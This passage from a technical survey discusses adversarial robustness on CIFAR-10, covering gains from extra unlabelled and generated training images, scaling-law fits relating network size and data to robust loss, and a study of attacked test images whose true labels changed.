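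Researchers have had to look outside the CIFAR-10 training set for more images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, which made the training data eleven times as large. Their network reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, the method they built on. A larger model doesn't explain the gain, because their network had 28 layers and the TRADES network had 34. RobustBench also lists two versions of a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, from October 2020. It reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it.

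### Generated images and scaling laws

Later work replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models. Wang and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to reach 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16, at a time when such training sets contained up to 50 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how robustness depends on the number of weights $N$, the number of images $D$ and the quality of the images. For perfect images, their second and third fits take the form

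$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E.$$

$L$ is a test loss that combines performance with and without an attack, and $E$ is the part that neither a larger network nor more data can remove. Lower-quality training images increase $E$. The team fitted the constants to networks with 6 to 316 million weights, trained on 5 to 100 million generated images.

For good images, the best way to use more computation is to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With the exponents from the second fit, the optimal network for ten times as many images has about eight times as many weights and takes about 84 times as much computation to train. A network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 2.2 times as many images, which takes about 10% more computation.

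The team confirmed that earlier networks had been too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' network with 267 million. The best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

The current record is at least as high as that 2024 result, and may be higher if newer entries have beaten it. Wang and colleagues' network is still the strongest of the ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* (2026). The CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64% robust accuracy. For comparison, an ordinary network in *VanillaBench* classifies 99.44% of unaltered images correctly.

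Generated images don't increase the theorems' $n$, which counts independent examples from the true distribution, because the generators learned from CIFAR-10's training images. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%. This suggests that ordinary adversarial training makes poor use of the original 50,000 images, so its error at that sample size is not a limit for every learner.

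Training on each generated image only once, as the team did for the scaling laws, also largely removes the generalization gap on the generator's own distribution, because the network can't memorise a set of images it never sees twice. The remaining error must come from other sources, including limits in the network, limits in its training, and differences between generated and real images.

### The gain from ten times as much data

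We can put the comparisons on a common scale by assuming that robust error falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in data:

| Comparison | Increase in images | Robust error | Reduction per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-layer VGG, CIFAR-100, real images | 5 times | 88% to 79% | 14% |
| TRADES and Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10, unlabelled images | 11 times | 46.9% to 40.5% | 13% |
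| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, generated images | about 1,000 times | 42.9% to 29.3% | 12% |
| $1/\sqrt n$ rate | 10 times | | 68% |

The third comparison probably overstates the effect of data, because training methods also improved between 2020 and 2023. Changes to the network alone can have an effect of similar size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points on its ensemble measure for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, compared with about 4.5 points per tenfold increase in images for the large network in the third row.

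The $1/\sqrt n$ rate in the theorems applies to a bound on the gap, while most of the table shows total error, part of which may be unavoidable. Subtracting an unavoidable error of 10% raises the reductions on CIFAR-10 only to about 16% or 17%, but a higher unavoidable error would change the conclusion. Two sample sizes can't determine both the rate and the unavoidable error, and the two errors in the second row also fit a $1/\sqrt n$ decline towards 37.7%. Larger networks with more data have since reached much lower errors, but 37.7% could still be the limit for that particular network and method.

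Bartoldson and colleagues used many more sample sizes, but their three fits still differ on the floor. For one set of high-quality images, the first fit, a power law without a floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The other two put the floor for the same images at 0.56 and 0.55, both above that prediction. The largest training run behind the fits used about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, 40,000 times fewer, so the measurements only weakly constrain the extrapolation.

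### Images that no longer match their labels

The second fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. To find out why, the team examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. After three team members and GPT-4 classified them, the team judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most human participants made the same mistake as the network.

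If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. This estimate is rough because the study had only three human participants and the attack targeted the network rather than the participants. But it suggests that perturbations of up to 8/255 can change the true labels of some images, in which case even the best classifier has a positive robust risk. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

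The team estimates that reaching the human level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for their best network. At the second fit's exponents, this means training on roughly 50,000 times as many images, all as good as real ones, for an average gain of less than four points with each tenfold increase in images.
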